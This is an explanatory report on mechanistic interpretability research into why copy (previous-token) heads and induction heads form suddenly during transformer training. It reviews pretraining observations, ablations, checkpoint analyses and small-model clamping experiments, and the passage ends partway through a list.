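# Why copy heads and induction heads appear suddenly during transformer training

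## What copy heads and induction heads do, and what "abrupt" means

Copy heads and induction heads are components of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Together, they let a model continue a pattern that has occurred once in its input. If a story has introduced "Vernon Dursley" and the word "Vernon" appears again, the pair raises the probability that the model will predict "Dursley" next. It would do the same for a name absent from the training data. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described the mechanism, in toy models small enough to analyze. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported that language models of many sizes acquire it within one short window early in training. During this window, repetition in the input goes from improving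 a model's predictions slightly to improving them a lot. Researchers still disagree about why the change is so sudden.

### Next-token prediction and the loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. A model that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of about 10.8, and one that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Training averages this loss over many positions and adjusts the model's weights (its learned numbers) in small steps to reduce the average.

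Although a model's weights stay fixed after training, it predicts the later tokens of a text better than the earlier ones because it has more text to go on. This is called in-context learning, and Olsson and colleagues measure it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. One of the simplest patterns a model can pick up this way is that "Dursley" follows "Vernon".

### One attention head

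A transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each position in the text. At the start, this vector encodes the token at that position and, in many designs, the position itself. Each layer then adds another vector to it. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one position to another.

Write $h_t$ for the vector at position $t$. The head multiplies it by learned matrices to get a query $q_t = W_Q h_t$, a key $k_t = W_K h_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V h_t$. The dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at an earlier position $s$ is a score for how relevant $s$ is to $t$. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

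$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The sum stops at $t$ because a model that could read later tokens could copy the next token instead of predicting it. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix $W_O$, and adds the result, $W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s} v_s$, to $h_t$.

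A head's queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its value and output matrices determine what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, so a head can select a position by one property and retrieve another, as an induction head must.

With five positions and equal scores, the softmax gives each position a weight of one fifth, so the head averages the whole context. This is uniform pooling, and its output shows only how often each token has occurred. If one score rises by 5, that position gets 97% of the weight. In a context of 500 positions, the same increase gives it only 23%, so a head that must pick out one token in a long text needs a much larger gap between scores.

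### The circuit at work on A B C A B

In the input A B C A B, where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens, the sixth token should be C if the pattern continues. Uniform pooling favours A and B instead, because each has occurred twice and C only once.

The copy head sits in an early layer. At each position, it puts nearly all its attention weight on the previous token and adds that token's identity to the current vector. It finds the previous token using the position information in the vectors. Elhage and colleagues explain that when position codes are built from sine waves, a shift by one place is a rotation, and the query and key matrices can learn the rotation that matches each query with the key one place back.

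After this layer, the vector at the third position holds both its own token, C, and the information that B came before it. It can hold both because a head can write into directions that the token hardly uses.

| Position | Token | Mark from the copy head | Does the mark match the last token, B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | no |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | yes |
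| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |
| 5 | B | preceded by A | no |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At the fifth position, its query comes from the token there, B, and its keys come from the marks. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, the score between positions $t$ and $s$ is high when the token before $s$ matches the current one, $x_t = x_{s-1}$. Only the third position meets this condition, so the head puts its weight there. Its value matrix reads the other piece of information in that position's vector, the token C, and the output raises the probability of C. If C does come next, the same process runs from the sixth position. The query is now C, the fourth position carries the mark "preceded by C", and the prediction is A. The circuit can repeat a passage of any length this way.

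The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A, B and C are. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving a two-layer model the same string of random tokens three times in a row, and the heads still attended to the right positions. When the current token has not appeared earlier, the heads they examined attend to the first token of the text and contribute nothing. Olsson and colleagues later used the random-token test to define an induction head as any head that shows this pattern of attention and copying on repeated random sequences. The test excludes heads that have only learned which words tend to follow which. Heads show the pattern to varying degrees, so the boundary of the category is somewhat fuzzy.

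### Why the circuit needs two layers

In the first layer, the key at the third position depends only on the token C and the position number 3, so it contains no information about the B before it. A first-layer head at the final B can easily find the earlier B, since the tokens match, but it then copies B. To copy C, it must give C a high score for some reason other than a matching token.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer made only of attention heads amounts to a table of word pairs plus a table of "skip-trigrams", which are rules such as "if 'keep' came earlier and the current word is 'in', make 'mind' more likely to come next". Many of these rules copy an earlier word to a place where it would be plausible. The model learns which placements are plausible during training, so the rules fail on pairings that first appear in the current text. The rules also interfere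 with one another. A head that has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in".

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a lower bound on the size of a one-layer transformer that can solve this task. At each position, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of dimension $m$ and numbers of $p$ bits does this on all inputs of length $n$ over three symbols, then $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and about $\log n$ bits.

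The proof uses a one-layer transformer to build a communication protocol between two people. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, and Bob holds an index $i$ and wants to learn Alice's $i$-th bit. If only Alice may send a message, she has to send at least $k$ bits, because she cannot tell which one Bob needs. The proof interleaves their inputs into one sequence of $2k+1$ symbols. Each of Alice's bits follows a slot that Bob fills, with a question mark in slot $i$ and a zero in all the others, and a final question mark ends the sequence. The induction answer at the end is the bit after the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants. In a single attention layer, the output at the last position is a ratio of two sums over positions, and each sum splits into a part that depends on Alice's symbols and a part that depends on Bob's. Alice can therefore send her weighted average and her share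 of the denominator for each head, on the order of $hmp$ bits in all, and Bob can finish the calculation. Since no message shorter than $k$ bits can work, $hmp$ has to be at least of order $k$. One layer is limited in this way because it summarizes Alice's symbols before combining any of them with the slot beside it, whereas a copy head combines them first.

The theorem's bound alone does not rule out a large one-layer model doing the task. Twelve heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers multiply to about 150,000, far above the 512-token contexts on which Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning. Training results, however, suggest that a second layer matters in practice. Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers, and Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and co-workers in which two-layer transformers learned the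 task while one-layer transformers were hard to train on it. Elhage and colleagues also mention a two-layer alternative to the copy-head route, which does arithmetic on position codes in models whose vectors carry them.

### Two meanings of "copy head"

The literature uses "copy" for both halves of the circuit. In this report, "copy head" or "previous-token head" means the first half, the head that attends to the previous token. Given A then B, it copies A to the position of B. This usage follows *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), whose Bayesian theory is the most detailed account of how this head forms.

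Elhage and colleagues say a head copies when it raises the probability of the token it attends to, wherever that token is. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying, though the model had no induction circuit. An induction head also copies in this sense. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, write that a repetition task needs both a previous-token head and a copy head, so their "copy head" is the later head in the pair. "Induction head" also varies in meaning. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, applies it to the whole function from input to output, and Lavie and colleagues call the copy head the first layer of an induction head. It is clearer to reserve "induction head" for the later head and to call the pair the induction circuit.

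### Three meanings of "abrupt"

"Abrupt" can describe how a skill appears as training time, the amount of training data or the size of the model increases.

A graph of loss against training time shows one run of one model. The loss stays nearly flat for many steps, then drops within a few. Olsson and colleagues observed this kind of change and called it a "phase change".

Lavie and colleagues trained small one-layer networks on between a few dozen and several hundred sequences and compared the networks' final attention patterns. Their theory concerns the most probable pattern given the data, which they separate from whether an optimizer reaches it. When the results are plotted against the amount of training data, each point is a different trained model, and the graph doesn't show the training steps that produced it. A jump on this graph means that a few more examples change which solution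 is best.

Most public debate about "emergence" concerns how abilities change with model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. One of their examples is an arithmetic test on which OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. They also call this a phase transition, so the same term is used for three different graphs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, deliberately use "phase transition" broadly, for qualitative shifts that may or may not be discontinuous. Lavie and colleagues use the term in the strict sense, as physics defines it.

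Some jumps in performance as models get larger probably come from the choice of score. Suppose a test counts an answer only if all ten of its tokens are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 35%, so a steady improvement looks sudden. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported cases but point to others where continuous measures also jump. This objection is weaker for induction heads, because the main evidence for their sudden appearance is the loss, which has no such threshold.

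A sudden improvement as model size increases can also be a by-product of sudden improvements during training. Baherwani and colleagues found that language models of the same size learn a repetition skill suddenly, but at different steps depending on their random starting weights, and that larger models learn it earlier on average. If every run stops at the same step, the larger models will tend to have the skill while some of the smaller ones lack it.

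Copy heads and induction heads could appear suddenly as training time increases or as the amount of data increases, and much of the disagreement over why they do comes from treating the two as one. In ordinary pretraining a model rarely sees the same text twice, so each step also brings new data, and an axis labelled "tokens seen" measures both. But the explanations are different. Gradient descent can stay for thousands of steps near a point where the slope is almost zero, even when the training set is far larger than the task requires, and more data would not remove that delay. The best solution can also change abruptly at a critical number of examples, even if training is slow and gradual both above and below that number.

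## What has been seen in language models during pretraining

The evidence that language models acquire the induction circuit suddenly comes mainly from Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers, each through a single training run. The small models have one to six layers. Some have only attention heads, while others also have multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which standard transformers use to process each position separately. The six full-scale models range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The team trained the small models for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved a snapshot every 50 steps. No model saw the same text twice.

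"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning at each training snapshot on 10,000 passages, as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Early in training, this difference is less than 0.15 nats (the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens it rises to about 0.4, which means the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. The difference then stays at about 0.4 for the rest of training. It is much the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, but one-layer models never reach it.

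For the large models, this window is only 1 to 2% of the training run. But each step covers about a million tokens, so the change still takes about 2,400 steps. It also takes about as many tokens as all the training before it. The timing varies too. The notes on the small models place the change at 1 to 3 billion tokens, and *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) gives a range of 64 million to 3 billion tokens across published work.

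Induction heads form in the same window. On the test with repeated random tokens, the scores of a few heads rise sharply while the in-context gain is rising. The training loss curve normally keeps flattening, but here it steepens again for a while, which shows up as a bump. This happens nowhere else in training, and not at all in one-layer models. Since the loss is averaged over many thousands of tokens, most skills that interest researchers, such as arithmetic, would be far too rare to visibly change the curve.

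The individual predictions that change are the ones an induction head would affect. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model becomes much better during the window at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It becomes worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

The training setup alone does not seem to explain these changes. The learning rate was still ramping up until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the small models' window, but the one-layer models had the same schedule and showed no bump. Models trained on the same dataset also saw the same text in the same order, but this included the one-layer models, and small models trained on a different dataset, made up only of books, went through the same change.

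### Removing induction heads and building in the copy head

To test whether induction heads cause the in-context gain or merely appear at the same time, Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they switched off one head in a saved model and measured the loss again. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads takes away almost all of the in-context gain, from the start of the window to the end of training. Removing most other heads slightly increases the gain, because a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more left to learn from the context.

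The ablations in their main results delete a head's output but keep every later head's attention pattern unchanged. They therefore don't remove the copy head's contribution to the induction head, which works by shaping that pattern. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the copy head more directly in a comment published with the paper. In two-layer attention-only models, he replaced the head's attention with perfect attention to the previous token, which recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. A similar replacement for the induction head, based on exact matches, recovered about 65%, so a simple rule describes that head less completely.

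The "smeared key" experiment changes how the circuit forms. Olsson and colleagues gave each head one extra trainable number, $\alpha$, and let it blend the key at each position with the key before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps $\alpha$ to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, the third position in A B C A B carries the key of B. A head at the final B can then attend to that position and copy C from it without relying on an earlier layer. If models fail to learn in context because they lack this shifted key, one-layer models should now succeed, and they do. Two-layer models learn earlier than with ordinary keys.

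Barez and colleagues explain why this is better evidence about development than an ablation. Removing a head from a trained model shows that the ability depends on the head at that point, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to appear. The smeared key alters the head's formation, and the ability's appearance shifts with it. A model that can look one token back without building a head for it acquires the ability sooner, so at least part of the delay is probably the time it takes to build the copy head. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of easier induction, since every head receives the blended keys and could use them for other kinds of matching. Olsson and colleagues also ran it only on models with one or two layers.

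They grade their own evidence as follows.

| Models | Induction heads account for some in-context learning | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | strong, causal | strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | strong, causal | medium, causal |
| Large | medium, correlational and mechanistic | medium, correlational |

There were no ablations on the full-scale models. Large models have room for many other pairs of heads that work together across layers, and if those form in the same window, they could account for more of the improvement than induction heads. The evidence is also stronger for the window than for the end of training, because the score could stay at 0.4 even if the mechanism producing it changed. Aoyama and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt in which a different set of heads does the in-context learning when a prompt contains a few worked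 examples. None of this affects the narrower claim that models learn to continue repeated patterns with induction heads, and that these heads form in a short window.

### The circuit in billion-parameter models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for the same heads in three open models with about 1 billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B was trained on the Pile, a mixed text collection. Xu lists the other two, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, as trained on a web corpus called DCLM. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. At up to ten checkpoints per model, Xu fed in random tokens containing one pair A B and, later, a second A. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it gave B at least 50 times the attention B would get if attention were spread evenly.

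By this test, the circuit reaches its final size of a few heads at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 20 billion in OLMoE and 23 billion in OLMo. These figures are upper limits, because the checkpoints are far apart. OLMoE's first published checkpoint is the one at 20 billion tokens. In Pythia, the strongest induction head gives B about 4 times the even share at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 times at 6.3 billion, the next checkpoint examined, so its rise could easily fall inside the window that Olsson and colleagues reported. Two of OLMo's three final induction heads already pass the test at 10 billion tokens.

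The data may not explain the difference between 6 and 20 billion tokens, because the models also differ in architecture and in how many tokens they process per step. OLMoE processes about twice as many as the other two, which would by itself make the circuit form later, according to a formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to training runs.

The same checkpoints show when attention sinks form. These are heads that put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. At least half of all heads are sinks by 264 billion tokens in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE, which is 11 and 21 times as many tokens as the induction circuit took to form. The gap is smaller at a lower threshold. Sinks already make up 10% of OLMoE's heads at 41 billion tokens, only twice the number of tokens the induction circuit took, and in Pythia they reach 10% at the same checkpoint where the induction heads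 appear. The share of sinks jumps from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints in OLMo but climbs more gradually in the other two models. Heads thus take on their roles at different times, so a theory of the induction circuit has to explain why that circuit forms when it does.

The ability to continue a pattern is more stable than the heads that provide it. Of all the heads in either the first set to pass Xu's test or the set that passes at the end of training, only about a third are in both. At 20 billion tokens, OLMoE's two strongest induction heads give the correct position 165 and 156 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. By the end of training, they give it only 3 and 1 times that amount. One of the two now attends to earlier copies of the current token, and removing it still hurts induction. In Pythia, the heads that dropped out of the passing set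 became attention sinks, and removing them no longer makes a difference. Each model is a single training run, so which heads change roles is probably a matter of chance.

### Removing copy heads from pretrained models

If large pretrained models use the two-part circuit, removing their copy heads should disable induction even though the induction heads are still there. In a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested this on the final versions of the same three models by setting to zero the outputs of the eight or nine heads in each model that attend most selectively to the previous token. Xu scored each model by the share of 2,000 random sequences on which its top prediction was the correct token.

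| Model | All heads intact | Copy heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The starting scores are very low. Out of 2,000 sequences, 4.05% is 81 correct answers and 1% is 20. These scores are still far above chance for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and the task is hard because A B occurs only once among more than 200 random tokens. Removing the copy heads leaves Pythia and OLMo with no correct answers. OLMoE also loses most of its ability when random heads are removed instead, so its result is less specific to copy heads.

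It is doubtful that the comparison with random heads removed as many heads as the copy-head test did, or took them from the same layers, because its figures are identical to those in Xu's separate ablation of three or four induction heads per model. In a related check on Pythia, eight other random selections gave scores from 0.65% to 28.3%. The results fit what Scherlis found in two-layer models and what the mechanism requires, but the evidence for copy heads in billion-parameter models still depends on a small number of correct answers and an uncertain control.

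### Could the measurement create the jump?

The best-known argument that sudden abilities are an illusion comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* It is the objection about tests that accept an answer only if every token is right. With a loss per token of $\ell$ and independent errors, the score on an answer of $k$ tokens is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx e^{-k\ell}$$

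Accuracy can therefore jump as models get larger even if $\ell$ falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Accuracy on multiplication and addition jumped with model size, but when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

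This argument is about model size, but the same arithmetic would apply to training time. It doesn't explain the change that Olsson and colleagues saw, because that bump appears in the loss per token itself.

An all-or-nothing score makes the jump in induction heads appear slightly later but does not create it. Aoyama and colleagues followed a GPT-2-style model with 125 million parameters using four measures: a head's attention to the correct position, its contribution to the correct prediction, the average rank of the correct token among all candidates, and accuracy. All four change abruptly at about the same time. Accuracy, the all-or-nothing score, rises slightly later than the others because it does not improve until the correct token ranks first.

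There is also evidence that continuous scores do not make every jump vanish. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, begins to improve once a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain level. This turning point remains when performance is measured by the probability of the correct answer or the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

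A logarithmic time axis can be more misleading. On an ordinary axis, a loss that decays exponentially, $e^{-t/\tau}$, falls fastest at the start and then levels off, with no initial plateau. Plotted against $\log t$, the same curve is flat for a long time, drops around $t = \tau$ and flattens again, which looks much like a sudden discovery. This problem doesn't affect the small models in Olsson and colleagues' study. Their snapshots are evenly spaced, and their loss curves, drawn on an ordinary axis, steepen during the window, which an exponential decay never does. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, raise the same worry and find a sudden change on an ordinary axis, but that change is in how a tiny character-level model starts to form words. It isn't visible in the loss, so the result adds little here.

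The large models were saved at widely spaced checkpoints, so a quantity that is low at one checkpoint and high at the next may have risen steadily in between. Olsson and colleagues saved the full-scale models only when the number of steps had doubled, so there are checkpoints at about 2.1 billion tokens and then at 4.3 billion or later. At most one falls inside the window, and they acknowledge being less confident about the shape of these curves. Xu's checkpoints are even further apart around the time the induction heads form. The results from these models show that the change happens early and are consistent with a sudden change, but they can't establish how sudden it is.

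Checkpoints for smaller models are close enough together to test whether the change is sudden. Olsson and colleagues have about 40 snapshots between 1 and 3 billion tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints within the first billion. In a model with 124 million parameters, Xu found that five induction heads began to produce varied, input-dependent output at one of two neighbouring checkpoints, step 800 or step 1,000. The choice of score therefore cannot explain the bump in the loss at any model size, and in small models neither can the time axis or the checkpoint spacing.

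A gradual change in the weights can cause a sudden fall in the loss. For example, if a head has to pick one position out of 500, and training steadily raises that position's score from 2 to 10 above all the others, the softmax gives it 1.5% of the attention at a lead of 2, 10% at 4, 45% at 6, 86% at 8 and 98% at 10. Most of the rise happens between leads of 4 and 8. The model uses these attention weights to make its predictions, so the predictions really do improve that fast, and the jump is not a measurement error.

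Induction heads may change internally before they start attending to the correct position. Xu measured how many different directions the output of Pythia's strongest induction head takes across the test sequences. This number rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.1 and 0.5 billion tokens, before the head attended to the correct position at all. But the head may not yet have been turning into an induction head, since the same measure also rises in heads that end up doing something else.

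## Small-model experiments that take the circuit apart

Changing how the induction circuit forms, as Olsson and colleagues did with smeared keys, requires training many models from scratch. Training a two-layer network on an artificial task can take minutes on a laptop, so researchers can supply part of the circuit in advance, or remove a shortcut from the data, and see how the plateau changes.

### From guessing a label to finding the right one

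Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a network to label an item using examples in its input. Each input contains eight items, each followed by its label, and then a target item for the network to label. There are 32 possible labels, and at least one of the eight items belongs to the target's class. An induction circuit can therefore solve the task by marking each label with the item before it and picking the label whose mark matches the target. Since a network could instead memorize the label of every class, Reddy tested the network on new classes with randomly assigned labels. For the experiments on timing, some training inputs also used new classes.

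The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier. Its accuracy on new classes rose slowly at first and then jumped to almost 100%, and six runs with different random starting weights were similar. During the slow phase, the network learned to choose among the eight labels in the input instead of all 32, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 3% to 12.5%, but the first layer still attended evenly to all tokens. When accuracy jumped, the first layer began attending to the previous token and the second layer began attending to the correct label.

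To find out which parts are necessary for the jump, Reddy replaced both attention layers with a formula containing only three trainable numbers. One sets how strongly each token attends to the previous token, another how strongly the target attends to a matching mark, and the last how much the target favours labels over items in general. This simplified network showed the same jump, even when the last number was kept at zero, so it can learn induction without first learning to attend to labels in general.

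Reddy then simplified further, to a loss that can be analyzed by hand. Let $\beta$ be the copy head's preference for the previous token, $\alpha$ the strength of the match in the second layer, and $\xi$ how strongly the classifier favours a label that it reads from the context. With $N$ labelled items in the input and $L$ possible labels, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left[1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(L-N)e^{-z'}\right]$$

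$$z = \xi\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad z' = \xi\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad y = \alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N}$$

The fraction in $y$ is the copy head's attention to the previous token, so $y$ is the score that the correct label receives in the second layer. $z$ is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the input, and $z'$ is its lead over the labels missing from the input.

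All three parameters start at zero, where the loss is $\log 32$, or 3.47, and only $\xi$ has a nonzero slope, of about 0.04 with these numbers. As $\xi$ grows, the classifier rules out the missing labels and the loss falls towards $\log 8$, or 2.08. The slope for $\alpha$ contains $\xi$ as a factor, and the slope for $\beta$ contains both $\xi$ and $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ can start to change only after $\xi$ has moved, and $\beta$ only after both have. The exponentials in the softmax then speed up learning by turning a steady rise in $y$ into a steep rise in attention to the correct label. Reddy attributes the sudden drop in loss to nested exponentials, where the output of one feeds into the next.

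The formula also predicts what happens without the slow phase. If every possible label appears in every input, then $L=N$, the term for missing labels vanishes, and the loss has no slope at the start, even along $\xi$, so the starting point is a saddle point. Reddy trained the full network with only eight labels, all of which appeared in every input. Two of six runs learned the in-context solution, and the other four settled slowly into a worse one. In this task, the easy partial solution helps, probably because it trains the classifier, which the final circuit also needs. Reddy notes that language models might not need this phase if they use the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them, a common design that could align the classifier from the start.

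### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

These few parts are enough to produce a jump in the stripped-down network, but that doesn't show which of them delays the full network. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested this by "clamping" in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). Throughout training, they overwrote some of the network's internal values with those a finished circuit would produce, so that the network had to learn only the rest.

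Each input consists of two images, each followed by its label, and then a query image from the same class as one of them. The images come from 50 classes in Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and the two labels in each input are chosen at random from five. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each. For a long time it split its prediction evenly between the two labels in the input, which gives 50% accuracy and a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99%, and the network also did well on characters and pairs of labels not seen in training.

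Singh and colleagues explain the method with a much simpler learning problem, in which three vectors have to reach target values but the loss depends only on their product:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k-a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

Suppose each vector is a single number, every target is 1, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.01. The slope for $a$ is $(1-abc)\,bc$, or about 0.0001, and the slopes for $b$ and $c$ are equally small. Each number therefore hardly changes until the other two have grown, which produces a plateau. Fixing $c$ at 1 raises the slope for $a$ to about 0.01 and shortens the plateau. Fixing both $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises it to 0.99, and $a$ then approaches its target exponentially with no plateau. A smooth exponential curve under clamping is therefore a sign that the part still being learned has no hidden components that depend on one another to grow.

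They applied the same test to the induction circuit, using a network with one active head in the second layer.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token, in one head | Everything else | Much the same |
| The copy head's whole output | Matching and copying the label | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
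| Copying the label | The copy head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The copy head's output and copying the label | Matching | Close to exponential |
| The copy head's output and matching | Copying the label | Smooth exponential |

From this, Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts slow one another's learning: the copy head, the match between the query and its marks, and the step that carries the chosen label to the output. This last step is easy to learn alone, but it lengthens the plateau when the network has to learn it together with the others. Earlier explanations had concentrated on the first two parts and treated copying the label as easy.

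Supplying the previous-token attention pattern alone makes surprisingly little difference, given that smeared keys made Olsson and colleagues' models learn earlier. The two results are compatible because smeared keys give a later head the previous token's key in a form it can use directly. With the attention pattern alone, the network still has to learn to write the previous token's identity into the current vector and to read it from there. Clamping the copy head's whole output removes the writing step. It also makes reading easier than in a normal network, because the second layer receives the previous token and the current token separately instead of added together. Some of the faster learning may come from this easier reading.

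When Singh and colleagues forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower. Their ablations suggest this happened because only three of these heads normally act as copy heads, while the others help prepare the labels for copying.

Adding classes delays the jump by slowing only the learning of matching, while adding labels delays it by slowing only the learning of copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

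Clamping can also correct a misleading impression from saved snapshots. Singh and colleagues took snapshots of an ordinary run, gave each one perfect attention to the correct label, and measured the loss. This should isolate how well the network copies labels, yet the loss still changed suddenly. When they supplied the same attention throughout training, copying improved smoothly. In the ordinary run, copying was held back until useful attention developed, so its sudden improvement does not mean that copying itself is hard to learn.

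### Abrupt learning without a softmax

Singh and colleagues' three-vector problem has a plateau although it contains only a product and no exponentials, which raises the question of whether a transformer needs the softmax to learn suddenly. Hoffmann and co-workers had blamed sudden learning on the very small gradients that a softmax can produce, so Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, removed the softmax. Their network had one layer and one head with linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights.

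The network receives 16 numbers from 1 to 16 and must repeat the first, then give the sum of each adjacent pair modulo 17. For an input beginning 5, 14, 3, the answer begins 5, 2, 0. Every training step used 256 new inputs, so the network could not memorize a fixed training set.

Learning was still abrupt. The network quickly learned to repeat the first number, but otherwise its loss stayed nearly flat before dropping suddenly. The same network with a softmax also learned suddenly, after a longer plateau. A softmax can therefore lengthen the plateau, but sudden learning in a transformer requires neither a softmax nor two attention layers. The experiment rules out nested softmaxes as the general cause, though they may still matter in Reddy's task. It does not rule out every nonlinear explanation, because the network's MLP and vector normalization are nonlinear.

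Attention improved before the loss did. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of total attention, ignoring signs, that went to the numbers each answer needs. This share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run, and a noticeable part of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was hardly falling. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of the network's neighbouring output tokens were identical, and the vectors at different output positions had become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Both figures began to fall during the plateau, as attention improved.

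To test whether attention controls the length of the plateau, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention at the correct positions by a constant during training. Multiplying by 10 from the first step sped up learning and limited the peak similarity between vectors to about 0.6. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau longer. Changing the attention this way also strengthens or weakens the useful signal that later layers receive, so the experiment is not quite a test of how fast the attention weights learn.

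A second intervention avoids that problem. Gopalani and Hu froze the embeddings and attention weights from a finished run and trained the other layers from scratch. The plateau disappeared. A substantial plateau remained when they instead froze a finished MLP, or finished embeddings together with the output layer. For this task, learning where to attend is the bottleneck. The correct positions depend only on where a number stands in the input. The same is true for a copy head, whereas induction heads have to match tokens, so the result bears more directly on copy heads. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn.

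### Counting tokens before counting pairs

In Reddy's task, learning an easy partial solution first made the full solution more likely. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where the partial solution seems to hinder learning the full one.

They trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of the next token depends only on the current one. Each sequence of 100 tokens came from a new chain with its own random probabilities, usually over two or three tokens, so the network had to work them out from the sequence. A nearly optimal method is to look at every earlier occurrence of the current token and count what came next. If token $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times with a successor, $c_{ij}$ of them being token $j$, the estimate for $j$ with $k$ possible tokens is

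$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

If A has been followed by B seven times out of nine in a two-token chain, adding one to each token's count gives B a probability of 8/11, or 73%, after the next A. An induction circuit can compute this estimate if its second head spreads its attention over all the matching positions instead of choosing one.

The two-layer networks had only attention heads. They went through three stages:

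- At first, they gave all tokens the same probability and made no use of the context.
- They then predicted each token according to how often it had occurred in the sequence, and stayed near this solution for a long time.
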